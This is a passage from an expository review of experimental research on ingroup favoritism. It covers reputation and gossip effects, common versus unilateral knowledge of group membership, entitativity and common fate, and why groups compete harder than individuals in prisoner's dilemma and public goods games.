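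The argument explains where groups come from better than it explains behavior in minimal group experiments, where participants favor people who have never helped them. A motive that began as a result of cooperation may still cause cooperation today. But the argument does undermine one common kind of evidence, because a survey showing that committed members cooperate more cannot establish whether the commitment or the cooperation came first.

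### Do people guard their reputation only among insiders?

Bounded generalized reciprocity predicts that people will cooperate more when others will hear about their choice, but only if those others belong to their own group. Some early evidence supported this. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reports that a picture of watching eyes made people more generous to ingroup members but not to outgroup members in an experiment from *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism* (Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi, 2010).

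Romano, Balliet and Wu tested the prediction in five experiments with 2,814 people in total. In the first two, they told some participants that their future partners would see their choices. In the other three, the partner could send a message about the participant to someone the participant might meet next. The table shows the average number of lottery tickets, out of 100, that participants gave or contributed.

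| Game | No future partner hears about the choice | A future partner may hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Public goods game | 45.1 | 50.9 |
| Dictator game, followed by a trust game | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 32.1 | 43.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Republicans and Democrats | 40.7 | 45.4 |

Reputation raised cooperation in all five experiments, and the increase never depended significantly on whether insiders or outsiders were involved. The last experiment was an especially strong test because it took place just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when relations between Republicans and Democrats were bitter. People gave 5.7 more tickets to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other, but the prospect of gossip affected how they treated both.

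In the public goods game, participants contributed 49.9 tickets when playing with ingroup members, 47.9 with strangers and 46.2 with outgroup members. Contributions with strangers were almost exactly halfway between the other two, as in the Japanese stag hunt, so we may again be unable to tell whether participants were being kind to insiders or cold to outsiders. In the dictator game, however, strangers received the same as outgroup members.

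*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017) extended the test to nationality. It reports that concern for reputation promoted trust and cooperation in all the societies, in addition to the usual favoritism toward compatriots. In the 42-nation study, publishing people's choices likewise made them more generous to everybody. If reputation raises cooperation with compatriots and foreigners by the same amount, it cannot explain why people cooperate more with compatriots.

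Studies of differences between individuals have not reliably supported the prediction either. Two earlier studies found that people who worry more about how others judge them also favor their own group more. Tateishi and Imada note that Horita and Hamada did not replicate this link in their 2024 study of fear of negative evaluation.

Imada and others responded to such findings in 2023 with a revised theory called dynamic indirect reciprocity. They propose that, without other information, people assume only members of their own group belong to their system of reciprocity. When the situation shows that outsiders can also affect their reputation, they extend the system to include them. This explains why gossip works across group lines, and it seems reasonable, since someone who trades with foreigners needs a good reputation abroad.

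If the revised theory is right, favoritism should also shrink when outsiders can pass on a reputation, since outsiders then matter in the same way as insiders. But favoritism toward compatriots in the 42-nation study was about as strong in public as in private, and gossip did not significantly reduce the gap in the experiment with Republicans and Democrats. Defenders of the theory could reply that people still expect more from insiders, but then expectations would explain the favoritism, rather than reputation.

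### Do people judge insiders' behavior more carefully?

A reputation system also needs rules for judging people. Mathematical models suggest that indirect reciprocity is more stable when observers distinguish between refusing to help someone who never helps others and refusing to help a generous person. This takes effort, because observers must remember how both the donor and the recipient behaved. Tateishi and Imada reasoned that people might make this effort only for their own group, where reputations matter most.

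In one experiment, 604 people in Japan, divided into Klee and Kandinsky groups, rated 16 fictional donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Each donor had either given money to a recipient or refused, and the recipient had given to others in either all or none of the past five rounds. The donor and the recipient could each belong to either group.

When the donor had given money, the recipient's reputation affected the donor's rating about 6 points more if both people belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other group. This supports the idea of a group-bounded system. Participants also rated donors about 16 points lower for refusing a generous recipient than for refusing a selfish one, but group membership made no clear difference to this gap.

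The support is therefore partial, and one result doesn't fit any version of the theory. Participants rated donors who had refused a generous recipient lower than donors who had refused a selfish one, but when asked whether they would give money to each donor, they were more willing to help the lower-rated ones. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation. The choice was hypothetical, so people may have answered carelessly, but the result suggests that ratings of reputation poorly predict whom people will help.

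### What if a partner shares one group but not another?

People belong to several groups at once, and the theories make different predictions about two players who share only some of them. Under bounded generalized reciprocity, one shared group should be enough to include the partner in the system of reciprocity, and sharing a second should not increase cooperation further. Under the social identity approach, cooperation should be highest when the players share both groups, because a partner who is partly an outsider makes the shared identity less distinct.

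Imada and colleagues tested this with American students and analyzed data from 367 of them. They told every student that their taste in paintings put them in Group A rather than Group B, and that their dot estimates put them in Group Y rather than Group X. The students then played a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma with four partners, one from each combination of groups. They could pass on up to 300 cents, which would double, and after each choice they guessed how much the partner had passed on.

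| Partner's groups | Groups shared | Average amount passed (cents) | Average amount expected (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and Y | Both | 209 | 201 |
| B and Y | Dots only | 181 | 165 |
| A and X | Paintings only | 170 | 153 |
| B and X | Neither | 168 | 145 |

Students passed clearly more money to a partner who shared both groups than to one who shared only one, as the social identity approach predicts. Sharing only the painting group raised the amount by 2 cents, which could have been chance. Sharing only the dot group raised it by 13 cents, and sharing both raised it by 41 cents. The combined effect was therefore larger than the sum of the two separate effects, although Imada and colleagues describe the two memberships as adding up.

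The psychological measures supported the other theory. Expectations explained the results at least in part, since students expected the most from partners who shared both groups and passed more to partners from whom they expected more. Students who identified more strongly with a group did not favor its members more, and students identified slightly more with the painting group even though it had the weaker effect on what they passed. Concern for reputation did not explain the results either.

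A possible explanation is that people trust only clear insiders, and that a partner who shares just one of their two groups does not qualify. Imada and colleagues raise this possibility, which would preserve bounded generalized reciprocity but require giving up its prediction that one shared group is enough. But the students, like the players in the stag hunt, stated their expectations only after choosing, so those expectations may partly reflect their choices. They also met all four partners in quick succession, which may have made the one who shared both of their groups stand out.

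## Does the effect depend on both sides knowing who belongs to which group?

The meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues found that people favor a fellow group member less, on average, when that person doesn't know they share a group. In some experiments, favoritism disappears under this unilateral knowledge, while in others more than half of it remains. The remaining favoritism matters to the dispute between the two theories because people who show it cannot be hoping that their partner will treat them better as a fellow member.

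### What the players know

Suppose Ann and Bob are both in the Klee group and play the prisoner's dilemma with doubled gifts. Under common knowledge, the experimenter tells Ann that Bob is in the Klee group and that he knows she is too. Under unilateral knowledge, which some papers call private knowledge, the experimenter tells her Bob's group but adds that Bob does not know hers. Bob then cannot favor her for being in his group. Ann should therefore expect no more from him than from a Kandinsky partner who also does not know her group, unless she thinks that people who like Klee are more generous to everyone.

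Suppose Ann passes 80% of whatever she expects to receive. Under common knowledge, she expects 6 units from a Klee partner and 4 from a Kandinsky partner, so she passes 4.8 and 3.2. Under unilateral knowledge, she expects 5 from each, so she passes 4 to each and no longer favors Klee members. Now suppose she also cares more about Klee members and passes them everything she expects to receive, but still passes 80% to Kandinsky members. She then favors Klee members by 2.8 units under common knowledge and by 1 unit under unilateral knowledge. That 1 unit reflects her preferences, since she expects the same from both partners.

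Unilateral knowledge also protects Ann's reputation. If she keeps her money, Bob may think she is selfish, but he cannot think she has let down a member of her own group. A drop in favoritism can therefore come from changed expectations, less concern about reputation, or both.

### How the manipulation began

The idea that favoritism depends on what people can get back predates this design. Romano, Balliet and Wu cite a 1989 study by Rabbie, Schot and Visser as evidence that favoritism disappears when ingroup members cannot reciprocate. In *Social exchange and solidarity*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2009) describe an early experiment on knowledge of group membership, conducted by Jin and Yamagishi in 1997. Participants who played a prisoner's dilemma with an ingroup or an outgroup member favored the ingroup under common knowledge but not at all under unilateral knowledge.

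In a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge of group membership could matter only because it changes what players expect of each other. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, therefore used a dictator game, where the recipient cannot give anything back. They compared bounded generalized reciprocity with a model in which sharing a group makes people less greedy but no less afraid of being exploited. Dictators have no reason to fear exploitation, so that model predicts that they will favor ingroup recipients whether or not the recipients know the dictator's group. Bounded generalized reciprocity predicts favoritism only under common knowledge, and the results supported this prediction.

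Letting the partner move first also removes uncertainty about what the partner will do. In *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity*, 89 participants moved second in a prisoner's dilemma, after a first player who had cooperated fully. They favored ingroup partners only when both players knew each other's group. This qualifies Simpson's finding that second movers return cooperation more often to their own group. Second movers may favor their own group partly because the partner will know that a fellow member made the choice.

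These two experiments are better evidence for concern about reputation than the 1997 experiment, because the participants did not have to predict anyone else's choice. But guilt aversion, the wish to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone, could also explain the results. Güth, Ploner and Regner applied this idea to ingroup bias in 2009. A recipient who knows that the dictator belongs to her group may expect a generous gift, and the dictator may feel guilty about giving less. If she doesn't know, she has no special reason to expect generosity. Hiding the dictator's group therefore does not separate guilt aversion from concern about reputation, because both could lead to the same behavior.

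### Does favoritism vanish or only shrink?

In Yamagishi and Mifune's 2009 experiment, the answer differed between men and women. They suspected that earlier studies had missed some favoritism because men and women took part together. According to one evolutionary theory, men have evolved a psychology for conflict between groups of men, which would make them favor their own group whatever they expected in return. The researchers therefore put 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University into same-sex sessions of eight.

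The students saw one another before choosing, but partitions separated them during the games, and their choices were anonymous. A picture test put them in a Klee or a Kandinsky group. Each then played six prisoner's dilemmas with different partners, starting each game with 100 yen. In four games they knew the partner's group, and they played one ingroup and one outgroup partner under common knowledge and one of each under unilateral knowledge. In the other two games they did not know the partner's group. They learned the results only after the last game.

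When group membership was common knowledge, men gave ingroup partners 14.3 yen more than they gave strangers whose group was unknown, and women gave them 10.2 yen more. Both men and women gave outgroup partners about as much as they gave strangers. When only the giver knew the other player's group, women showed no favoritism, but men still gave clearly more to ingroup partners than to outgroup partners or strangers.

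*Supplemental Information for Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-group Members* (Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune) reports another prisoner's dilemma experiment with minimal groups, in which 180 participants met partners under both knowledge conditions. The table gives effect sizes from the two experiments for how much more participants gave to ingroup than to outgroup partners, and how much more they expected from ingroup partners.

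| Participants | Extra giving, common knowledge | Extra giving, unilateral knowledge | Extra expected, common knowledge | Extra expected, unilateral knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Yamagishi and Mifune | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Women, Yamagishi and Mifune | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Kajiwara and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.06 |

When only one side knew who belonged to which group, the difference in expectations disappeared almost entirely for everyone. Favoritism vanished only among the women, although it should have vanished for everyone if expectations were its only cause. Kajiwara and colleagues found that 60% of the favoritism remained. This is hard to reconcile with Yamagishi and Mifune's summary of the earlier studies, that participants generally favor their own group when, and only when, they expect its members to do the same.

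The evidence for a difference between men and women is tentative because it comes from a single experiment. If the choices of the two sexes were equally variable, their results under unilateral knowledge differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. For men, the drop from 0.68 to 0.46 was not statistically significant, so hiding their membership may have had no effect on them.

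The results also do not support the idea that the men wanted to hurt the other group. Men gave outgroup partners about as much as they gave strangers, although Yamagishi and Mifune had predicted they would give less. The difference was only d = 0.07 and easily explained by chance. Men who scored higher on a scale of support for dominance between groups did not favor their own group more.

Kajiwara and colleagues' participants seem to have treated outgroup partners slightly worse than strangers. Under unilateral knowledge, gifts to strangers differed by 0.26 from gifts to ingroup partners and by 0.15 from gifts to outgroup partners. Since ingroup and outgroup gifts differed by 0.39, gifts to strangers must have fallen between the two. Most of the favoritism was still extra generosity to ingroup partners.

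### A test with a cheaper form of cooperation

Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013) tested the manipulation on a larger scale, with 410 students. They used a two-person dilemma in which each player decided how much to contribute. A player's payoff was

payoff = E − cᵢ + 0.75 × (cᵢ + cⱼ),

where E is the endowment, cᵢ is the player's own contribution and cⱼ is the partner's. A contributed unit costs the giver one unit and returns 0.75 to each player, so the giver loses a quarter of a unit and the partner gains three quarters.

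With an endowment of 10 units, both players end with 15 if both contribute everything and with 10 if neither contributes. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with 7.5 and the other with 17.5. This game is a social dilemma like the earlier ones, but a player gives up less for each unit the partner gains.

Guala and colleagues formed groups in three ways to check that their findings did not depend on one procedure. Sharing a group reliably raised contributions only under common knowledge, when both sides knew they shared a group and knew that the other side knew it too. The effects were inconsistent when only one side knew. This fits the idea that a group label works mainly by changing what people expect from each other.

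However, Chen and Li's estimates suggest that this game would reveal little about preferences. A player who puts weight w on the partner's payoff gains from contributing another unit if 0.75 × w is greater than 0.25 × (1 − w), that is, if w is above 0.25. For players who are ahead, Chen and Li estimated weights of 0.474 for ingroup partners and 0.323 for outgroup partners, both above 0.25. Such players would therefore match the contribution they expected from either kind of partner, and would favor the ingroup only if they expected more from it.

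The lack of a reliable effect in Guala and colleagues' game is thus compatible with people caring more about ingroup members. If Chen and Li's estimates apply to Yamagishi and Mifune's students, the doubled game those students played is a better test, because the weight it requires, one third, lies between the two estimates.

### Is it expectations or reputation?

Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi (2009) examined expectations more directly by asking people whom they would trust to divide money. Participants chose between an unknown sum from an ingroup member and one from an outgroup member. According to *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, they strongly preferred the ingroup member only when they believed that this person knew the participant's group.

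The choice cost participants nothing and could not make them look generous or mean, so it shows what they believed about other people. They thought that members of their group would be nicer to *them*, not just nicer in general. This belief gives a person a reason to cooperate more with insiders under common knowledge but not under unilateral knowledge. According to Imagawa and colleagues, bounded generalized reciprocity also holds that people approach a dilemma with an insider as if their interests were aligned, and expect the insider to do the same.

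Imada, Mifune and Shimizu (2024) tested whether expectations or reputation explains favoritism in two studies, one with a giving game and one with a prisoner's dilemma. The results supported expectations but not reputation. This is hard to reconcile with Yamagishi and Mifune's 2008 dictator game, in which dictators showed favoritism only when the recipient knew their group, even though they had nothing to expect from the recipient.

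Other dictator games have given mixed results. Everett, Faber and Crockett note in a second 2015 paper, *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour*, that some studies found favoritism only when the recipient could identify the dictator as an ingroup member, while others found it even when dictators were anonymous. Ockenfels and Werner (2014) found that dictators favored ingroup recipients even when the recipients did not know about the shared group, but favored them more strongly when they did know.

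In their own two experiments, Everett and colleagues gave participants £18 and had them make 40 choices about other people's lotteries. For example, participants could pay £1 to raise another person's chance of winning £10 from 20% to 80%. In the second experiment, they could pay to reduce someone's chance of losing money. In public rounds, the other person would learn the participant's choice and group if that round counted for payment. In private rounds, the other person would not learn the participant's group or even that anybody had made a choice.

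Participants helped ingroup members more and helped everyone more in public, but they did not favor the ingroup significantly more in public than in private. Everett and colleagues conclude that people prefer to help their own group, perhaps out of habit. But they analyzed data from only 29 people in one experiment and 30 in the other. That was enough to detect a moderate effect, but they could have missed a fall in favoritism of about 40%, like the one in Kajiwara and colleagues' data. They also excluded 21 of the 80 people they recruited, because of technical problems or because the participants had guessed the hypothesis or noticed the deception.

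Romano and colleagues also found no effect in a much larger dictator game, but there was hardly any favoritism to reduce. Participants gave an average of 31.8 lottery tickets to ingroup partners and 31.0 to outgroup partners.

If people favor ingroup members to protect their own reputation, those who worry most about being judged should show the most favoritism. Mifune and Yamagishi (2015) found this pattern in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, a study of 92 non-students. Participants favored their ingroup only when group membership was common knowledge, and in that condition those who feared negative evaluation more showed stronger favoritism.

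Kajiwara and colleagues found a similar but weak link. Fear of negative evaluation correlated with favoritism at 0.17 under common knowledge and 0.14 under unilateral knowledge. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Fear of being judged therefore predicted favoritism about as well when the partner could not judge the person as a fellow group member, contrary to the reputation account.

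The evidence that expectations matter is stronger than the evidence that reputation does. Participants' guesses and their choices about whom to trust both change sharply when the partner doesn't know their group.

### Do players understand the unilateral condition?

Unilateral knowledge, where only one of two people knows the other's group, is unusual outside the laboratory. Something like it happens when a traveler overhears a stranger speaking her language and realizes that he comes from her country, although he has not noticed her. But she can introduce herself, and she may feel that he could find out at any moment, whereas a participant in an experiment has to act as if the other person will never find out.

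Participants seem to understand the instructions. In Yamagishi and Mifune's 2009 experiment, only two of 133 students misidentified who knew what in at least two of the four relevant games. Their guesses about partners' gifts are stronger evidence, because both men and women expected much more from ingroup than outgroup partners under common knowledge, but almost the same from both under unilateral knowledge.

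Like the players in the stag hunt, the students gave these guesses after choosing, but they do not seem to have adjusted the guesses to fit their choices. Under unilateral knowledge, men gave more to ingroup partners but did not say they expected more from them, which they should have done if they were justifying their choices.

Participants who understand the instructions may also guess the purpose of the experiment. A student who plays the same game six times, and reads each time whether her partner knows her group, may conclude that this is supposed to affect her choice. Putting each person in only one condition would reduce this problem but require many more people.

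Even if everyone understands, a lack of favoritism under unilateral knowledge can have more than one explanation. Romano and colleagues point out that common knowledge also makes people more aware of their shared identity. Someone who reads that her partner knows they are both in the Klee group may feel more like a member of it than someone who reads that her partner doesn't know. If so, unilateral knowledge weakens the feeling of membership that is central to the social identity approach, and favoritism could disappear even if that approach is right.

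Romano and colleagues add that most of these experiments involve a single encounter with no future dealings, so participants could not benefit from a good reputation. The studies they reviewed also did not measure whether participants worried about their reputation.

Small samples are another problem. The estimated effect among the 63 women in the 2009 experiment was exactly zero, but the margin of error was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The data are therefore compatible with a true effect of 0.19, the meta-analysis's average for dictator games and similar situations. An experiment of this size can rule out strong favoritism when only one side knows who belongs to which group, but it can miss a weak preference for insiders.

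In Yamagishi and Mifune's version of bounded generalized reciprocity, people should drop the habit of favoring their own group when it clearly cannot work. The men in their experiment, and the participants in Kajiwara and colleagues', knew that a partner who was unaware of their group would not favor them, but they favored the partner anyway. This makes their favoritism hard to dismiss as a leftover habit. Either the habit is harder to switch off than the theory allows, or some people care more about members of their own group.

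## Does it matter how much a set of people looks like a single unit?

In the experiments so far, two people either share a group or do not, but groups also differ in how much they seem like a single unit. A rowing crew, for example, is more unified than a line at a bus stop. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the word *entitativity* for this quality in 1958. Increasing a group's entitativity can raise cooperation within it. It can also make the group compete harder with other groups, mainly when its members gain or lose together.

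Campbell borrowed his cues from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people see separate dots as one figure. Max Wertheimer described such cues in 1923. Dots that move together have a common fate, dots that lie close together have proximity, and dots of the same color have similarity. In laboratory experiments, people usually have a common fate if they win or lose together, proximity if they sit together, and similarity if they share tastes or traits.

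When a person's own group looks like a single unit, she may expect its members to help one another and want to help them herself. She may also expect the members of an opposing group that looks like a unit to act together against her. An experiment that makes both groups look more unified can therefore raise cooperation within them and lower it between them.

### Do people cooperate more in a more unified group?

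In *Perceived ingroup entitativity and intergroup bias*, Gaertner and Schopler (1998) varied how much group members interacted and whether their group was competing with another. Members who had interacted saw their group as more of a unit, whether or not it was competing. Perceived unity also accounted statistically for the link between a clear boundary around the group and favoritism toward it. They conclude that favoritism arises from what happens inside a group rather than from its relations with other groups. But people who have interacted may also like and trust one another more, so perceived unity may accompany favoritism without causing it.

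Eckel and Grossman (2005), in *Managing diversity by creating team identity*, tested whether a stronger team identity stops people from free riding. They created teams in the laboratory, strengthened members' identification with them to different degrees, and had them play a repeated public goods game presented as team production. According to Charness and Chen (2020), in *Social Identity, Group Behavior, and Teams*, merely belonging to a team did not overcome self-interest, but activities such as solving a problem together raised cooperation.

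This seems to conflict with Chen and Li's finding that a chat with the group hardly changed behavior. But their participants played two-person games and learned the results only at the end. In a repeated public goods game, conditional cooperators give more when others have given more, so a little extra trust at the start may keep contributions higher for several rounds.

In another experiment in Charness and Chen's review, players solved anagrams in groups as a team-building exercise. The puzzles were easy enough that nearly every group succeeded, and the exercise greatly increased players' contributions in a later public goods game. But when players could choose whom to play with, those with large endowments tended to join other rich players instead of their former teammates.

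Giving a group a common fate often changes the payoffs of the later game, which team building does not do. In a 2007 experiment by Gary Charness and others, also in the review, some players received a share of what their group earned. Players who shared payoffs and faced an ingroup member cooperated at twice the rate of players in the other three combinations.

The payoffs alone could explain this. In the prisoner's dilemma with doubled gifts, a player who receives a third of what fellow members earn gets back 0.67 for each unit she gives an ingroup partner, so the gift costs her only 0.33. Giving a unit to an outgroup partner costs her the full unit. Even a selfish player who makes occasional mistakes would cooperate more with the ingroup partner, whether or not she thinks of the group as a single entity.

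In *"We" Are Remedy for Solidarity*, Ruan, Wu and Wu (2026) kept the payoffs the same while changing how unified a group seemed. They led 192 college students to believe that they were in groups of three and that their group had done well or badly on a reasoning test. The students then repeatedly chose between an easy and a difficult task to earn points for the group. The more points the group earned, the more likely its members were to receive a bonus together. This resembles a public goods game in which people contribute effort instead of money.

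The main results come from 12 choices in which the difficult task could earn two points and the easy task could earn one. The table shows how often students chose the difficult task.

| | Group had done badly | Group had done well |
|---|---|---|
| Less unified group | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| More unified group | 7.7 | 7.8 |

Looking like a single unit affected members' effort only after the group had poor results, when it prevented a large drop. Poor results also made the group look less like a unit, by about as much as the researchers' manipulation made it look more like one. Members of a failing group may therefore put in less effort partly because the group seems less like a unit.

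The experiment also gives the social identity approach some support. Students whose group had done badly identified with it more if it seemed unified, and this stronger identification helped explain their extra effort. They reported their identification before the effort task, so the effort cannot have produced it. But the researchers did not vary identification separately, so something else that came with unity, such as an expectation that the others would try hard, could have caused both the identification and the effort.

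Common fate seems to matter more than proximity in making a set of people look like a single unit. In *The impact of group entitativity on negative outcome allocations* (Moscatelli and Rubini, 2013), 215 people allocated negative outcomes to members of minimal groups. The experimenters used proximity and common fate to increase some groups' entitativity, or how much they looked like a unit. In the common-fate condition, one group in each session received coupons and the other did not. Greater entitativity increased discrimination, and common fate had a strong effect.

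In an earlier experiment, Moscatelli and Rubini (2011) asked people to describe, in their own words, how ingroup or outgroup members allocated negative outcomes. Their language favored the ingroup only when members shared a common fate; seating the groups apart was not enough. The bias mostly took the form of harsher language about the outgroup, which is unusual because the cooperation experiments have found little outgroup derogation. But speakers lose nothing by using harsh words, and a group that misses out on coupons has a reason to resent the group that gets them. In the 2013 experiment, members of the groups without coupons favored their own side more on one of the measures.

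### Why do groups compete harder than individuals?

Two groups that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other usually cooperate less than two individuals do. Psychologists call this the interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect, or discontinuity effect. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, analyzed 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. Researchers in this field call any uncooperative choice "competitive," even if the player only wants to avoid being exploited.

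Most explanations involve greed and fear. In the 10-unit prisoner's dilemma, greed is a motive for a player to keep her units if she expects her partner to pass everything, because she can end with 30 units instead of 20. If she expects her partner to keep everything, fear is a motive to keep her own, because passing them all would leave her with none instead of 10.

Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, describe why groups might have more greed and fear than individuals. Members can support one another in pursuing their shared self-interest, feel more anonymous, and may think they ought to put their own group first, all of which make greed easier to act on. People also expect groups to be more aggressive than individuals, so they are more afraid when facing a group.

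The conditions that strengthen the effect mostly fit this account. Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap between groups and individuals when the conflict of interest was severe, which strengthens both motives. The gap was also larger when members decided as a group instead of individually, and when participants could communicate freely. Communication may help individuals more than groups because individuals find one another's promises easier to believe.

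The gap between groups and individuals was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Against such an opponent, greed gains little and there is little reason to fear being exploited. The prospect of meeting again may work in a similar way. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues found that this prospect made groups less competitive but had no such effect on individuals.

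In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther found that groups, as usual, cooperated less than individuals in a standard prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated more in a version whose outcomes depended partly on chance. Greed, fear and members' power to persuade one another were all weaker in that version. The researchers suggest that people deciding for a group also want to avoid guilt and blame.

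Experimenters can separate greed from fear by varying the number of people on each side. Greed should increase with the size of a player's own side, and fear with the size of the opposing side. Mifune and colleagues report that in earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, competitive choices were least common when one person faced another and most common when three faced three. The rates for one against three and three against one were in between, as expected if both motives matter.

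Mifune and colleagues then tried a game in which greed was an unlikely motive for attacking. Each of their 399 students started with 500 yen, and either side could strike the other. The first strike cost the attackers 100 yen each and their opponents 400 yen each. If nobody struck, everyone kept their 500 yen, so striking made financial sense only for those who feared an attack.

Groups struck other groups about as often as individuals struck other individuals, roughly 40% of the time. Fear of groups should have made individuals strike groups more often than they struck other individuals, but the difference was not significant. This suggests that fear alone does not produce the discontinuity effect. But each condition had only 50 individuals or groups making the choice, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

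Groups that faced a single person struck about twice as often as the players in any other condition, which nobody had predicted. This may be because a successful strike by the person would have cost the group 1,200 yen in total, while one by the group would have cost the person only 400 yen.

Discussion can also push a group toward competition, even if its members are no greedier or more fearful than other people. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) describes an experiment by Morgan and Tindale in which groups of three stated their preferences privately before agreeing on a joint choice. Groups competed 91% of the time when two of the three members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two wanted to cooperate.

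This asymmetry can have a large effect. Suppose 30% of people want to compete, and that unanimous groups do what their members want. If groups of three decided by majority vote, about 22% of them would compete. With Morgan and Tindale's figures, about 43% would. Discussion would therefore make groups look much more competitive than individuals, although nobody's initial preference had changed.

### Do people compete to please their own group?

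Members of a group may also compete because they think the others want them to. The 2015 accountability paper tested this with 236 women at the University of Southampton. Each woman sat in a separate cubicle, with two others on her side of the room. After a minute's conversation by video, she played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with the person opposite. In the group condition, the three people on each side were a team and expected to split their earnings equally. In the individual condition, each person expected to keep her own earnings.

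The experimenters told half of the participants that they would later meet the two others on their side to discuss their decisions. The rest expected their choices to stay private. The table shows how often participants made the competitive choice.

| | Choice stays private | Others on the same side will discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 17% | 14% |
| Group members | 26% | 50% |

Ordinary selfishness cannot explain this pattern. If competing earns a group member an extra 10 units, she keeps only 3.3 and her two teammates get the rest, so competing with an outsider can be a way of cooperating with her own group. She has less to gain for herself than someone playing alone, yet group members who expected a discussion competed more than three times as often as individuals who expected one.

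About half of the group members thought their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected to account for their choices in a discussion afterward. But this belief was clearly associated with their choices only when they expected the discussion. Concern for reputation within the group, which did little to explain favoritism in the earlier experiments, may therefore matter more when the group has a shared interest in beating someone else.

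Whether anonymity makes groups more competitive depends on who the decision is hidden from. People may exploit an opponent more readily if the opponent can't tell who made the decision, but hiding the decision from their teammates removes the pressure to put the team first.

Two earlier experiments support the main result. Wildschut and others found in 2002 that group members competed more when they expected to discuss their choices with their group, and Pinter and others found in 2007 that leaders competed more when they were accountable to their group. The evidence is weaker for the new claim that accountability widens the gap between groups and individuals. This effect was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.041) but not in an alternative one (p = 0.085). The main analysis also appears to include 137 pairs, although 236 participants can form only 118.

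### Which cue makes groups more competitive?

In *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Insko, Wildschut and Cohen (2013) tested whether Campbell's cues lead three people who face three others to behave like a group instead of like three individuals. In their first experiment, they varied common fate, proximity and similarity within both sets of three. The two sets competed more when the members of each shared a common fate. Proximity and similarity had no consistent effect.

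That experiment changed both sides at once, so it could not show whether people were responding to their own group's unity or to their opponents'. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the cues for only one set, the "targets." The three people in the other set, the "observers," sat in separate rooms. When the targets shared a common fate, both the targets and the observers competed more.

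The observers' response is more informative because the manipulation had not made their own set more of a unit, so they must have been reacting to the people they faced. The statistical analysis fits the distinction between greed and fear. Common fate made people see their own set as more of a unit, which went with greater greed, and made them see the other set as more of a unit, which went with greater fear. These results are consistent with perceived unity causing the greed and the fear, but cannot prove that it did.

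The observers may also have predicted their opponents' behavior correctly without thinking about unity. If the targets shared their earnings, for example, an observer could reason that each would feel obliged to earn money for the other two. Her fear of competition would have been justified, because the targets did compete more.

### Is common fate a perception or a change in payoffs?

Sharing earnings makes a set of people look more like a group, but it also changes who benefits from each choice. An experiment that compares people who share earnings with people who don't cannot separate these two effects.

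The accountability experiment suggests that sharing earnings may not be enough to make group members more competitive. When choices were private, group members who shared their earnings competed only 9 percentage points more often than individuals, a difference that could have been due to chance. They were clearly more competitive only when they expected a discussion with their teammates.

*Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (2013) reports two experiments that changed how people saw themselves while controlling for payoffs. In the first, making people think of themselves as members of a minimal group was enough to increase defection in a prisoner's dilemma. This happened both when one person played another and when three people with linked outcomes played three others.

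The second experiment used a game in which each player's choice determines only what the other side receives. A player can't earn more by giving less, and doesn't need to give less to protect herself. Even so, people who thought of themselves as group members were less generous, which the researchers attribute to a stronger wish to come out ahead of the other group. Tajfel's schoolboys had shown the same wish when they accepted fewer points for their own group in order to increase its lead.

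A label can therefore make people more competitive without any change in payoffs, but common fate may not work the same way. A better test of common fate would give group members a shared outcome unrelated to the game, such as a lottery prize that all or none of them receive, and then have them play for separate earnings. Moscatelli and Rubini's coupons come close to this and did increase discrimination, but their participants were allocating outcomes to other people and had no money of their own to lose.

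## Does competition between groups raise cooperation within them?

In public goods experiments, competition between groups almost always raises contributions within groups, and often roughly doubles them. One reason is that most contests lower the personal cost of contributing, because the contributor gains when her group does well. But contributions can also rise when a contest leaves that cost unchanged.

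### How a contest makes contributing cheaper

In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 students in Finland play two versions of a public goods game for real money. In the basic version, players in groups of four each had 20 units, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group put into a shared pool. In the competitive version, they also paired the groups and compared their total earnings. The group that earned less paid the other group twice the difference, and the members of each group shared the gain or loss equally.

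In the basic game, contributing one unit changes a player's payoff by −1 + 2/4 = −0.5. In the competitive game, the same unit also improves her group's result against its rival. The unit becomes two in the pool, so her group's total earnings rise by one, and the difference between the groups moves by one in her group's favor. This is worth two units to the group, or 0.5 to each of its four members, even if the group is losing, because a losing group then has less to pay. The 0.5 cancels her loss from contributing, so a player earns the same whatever she contributes.

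| Effect of one contributed unit on | Basic game | Competitive game |
|---|---|---|
| The giver | −0.5 | 0 |
| Each of her three group mates | +0.5 | +1 |
| Each of the four rivals | 0 | −0.5 |
| All eight players together | +1 | +1 |

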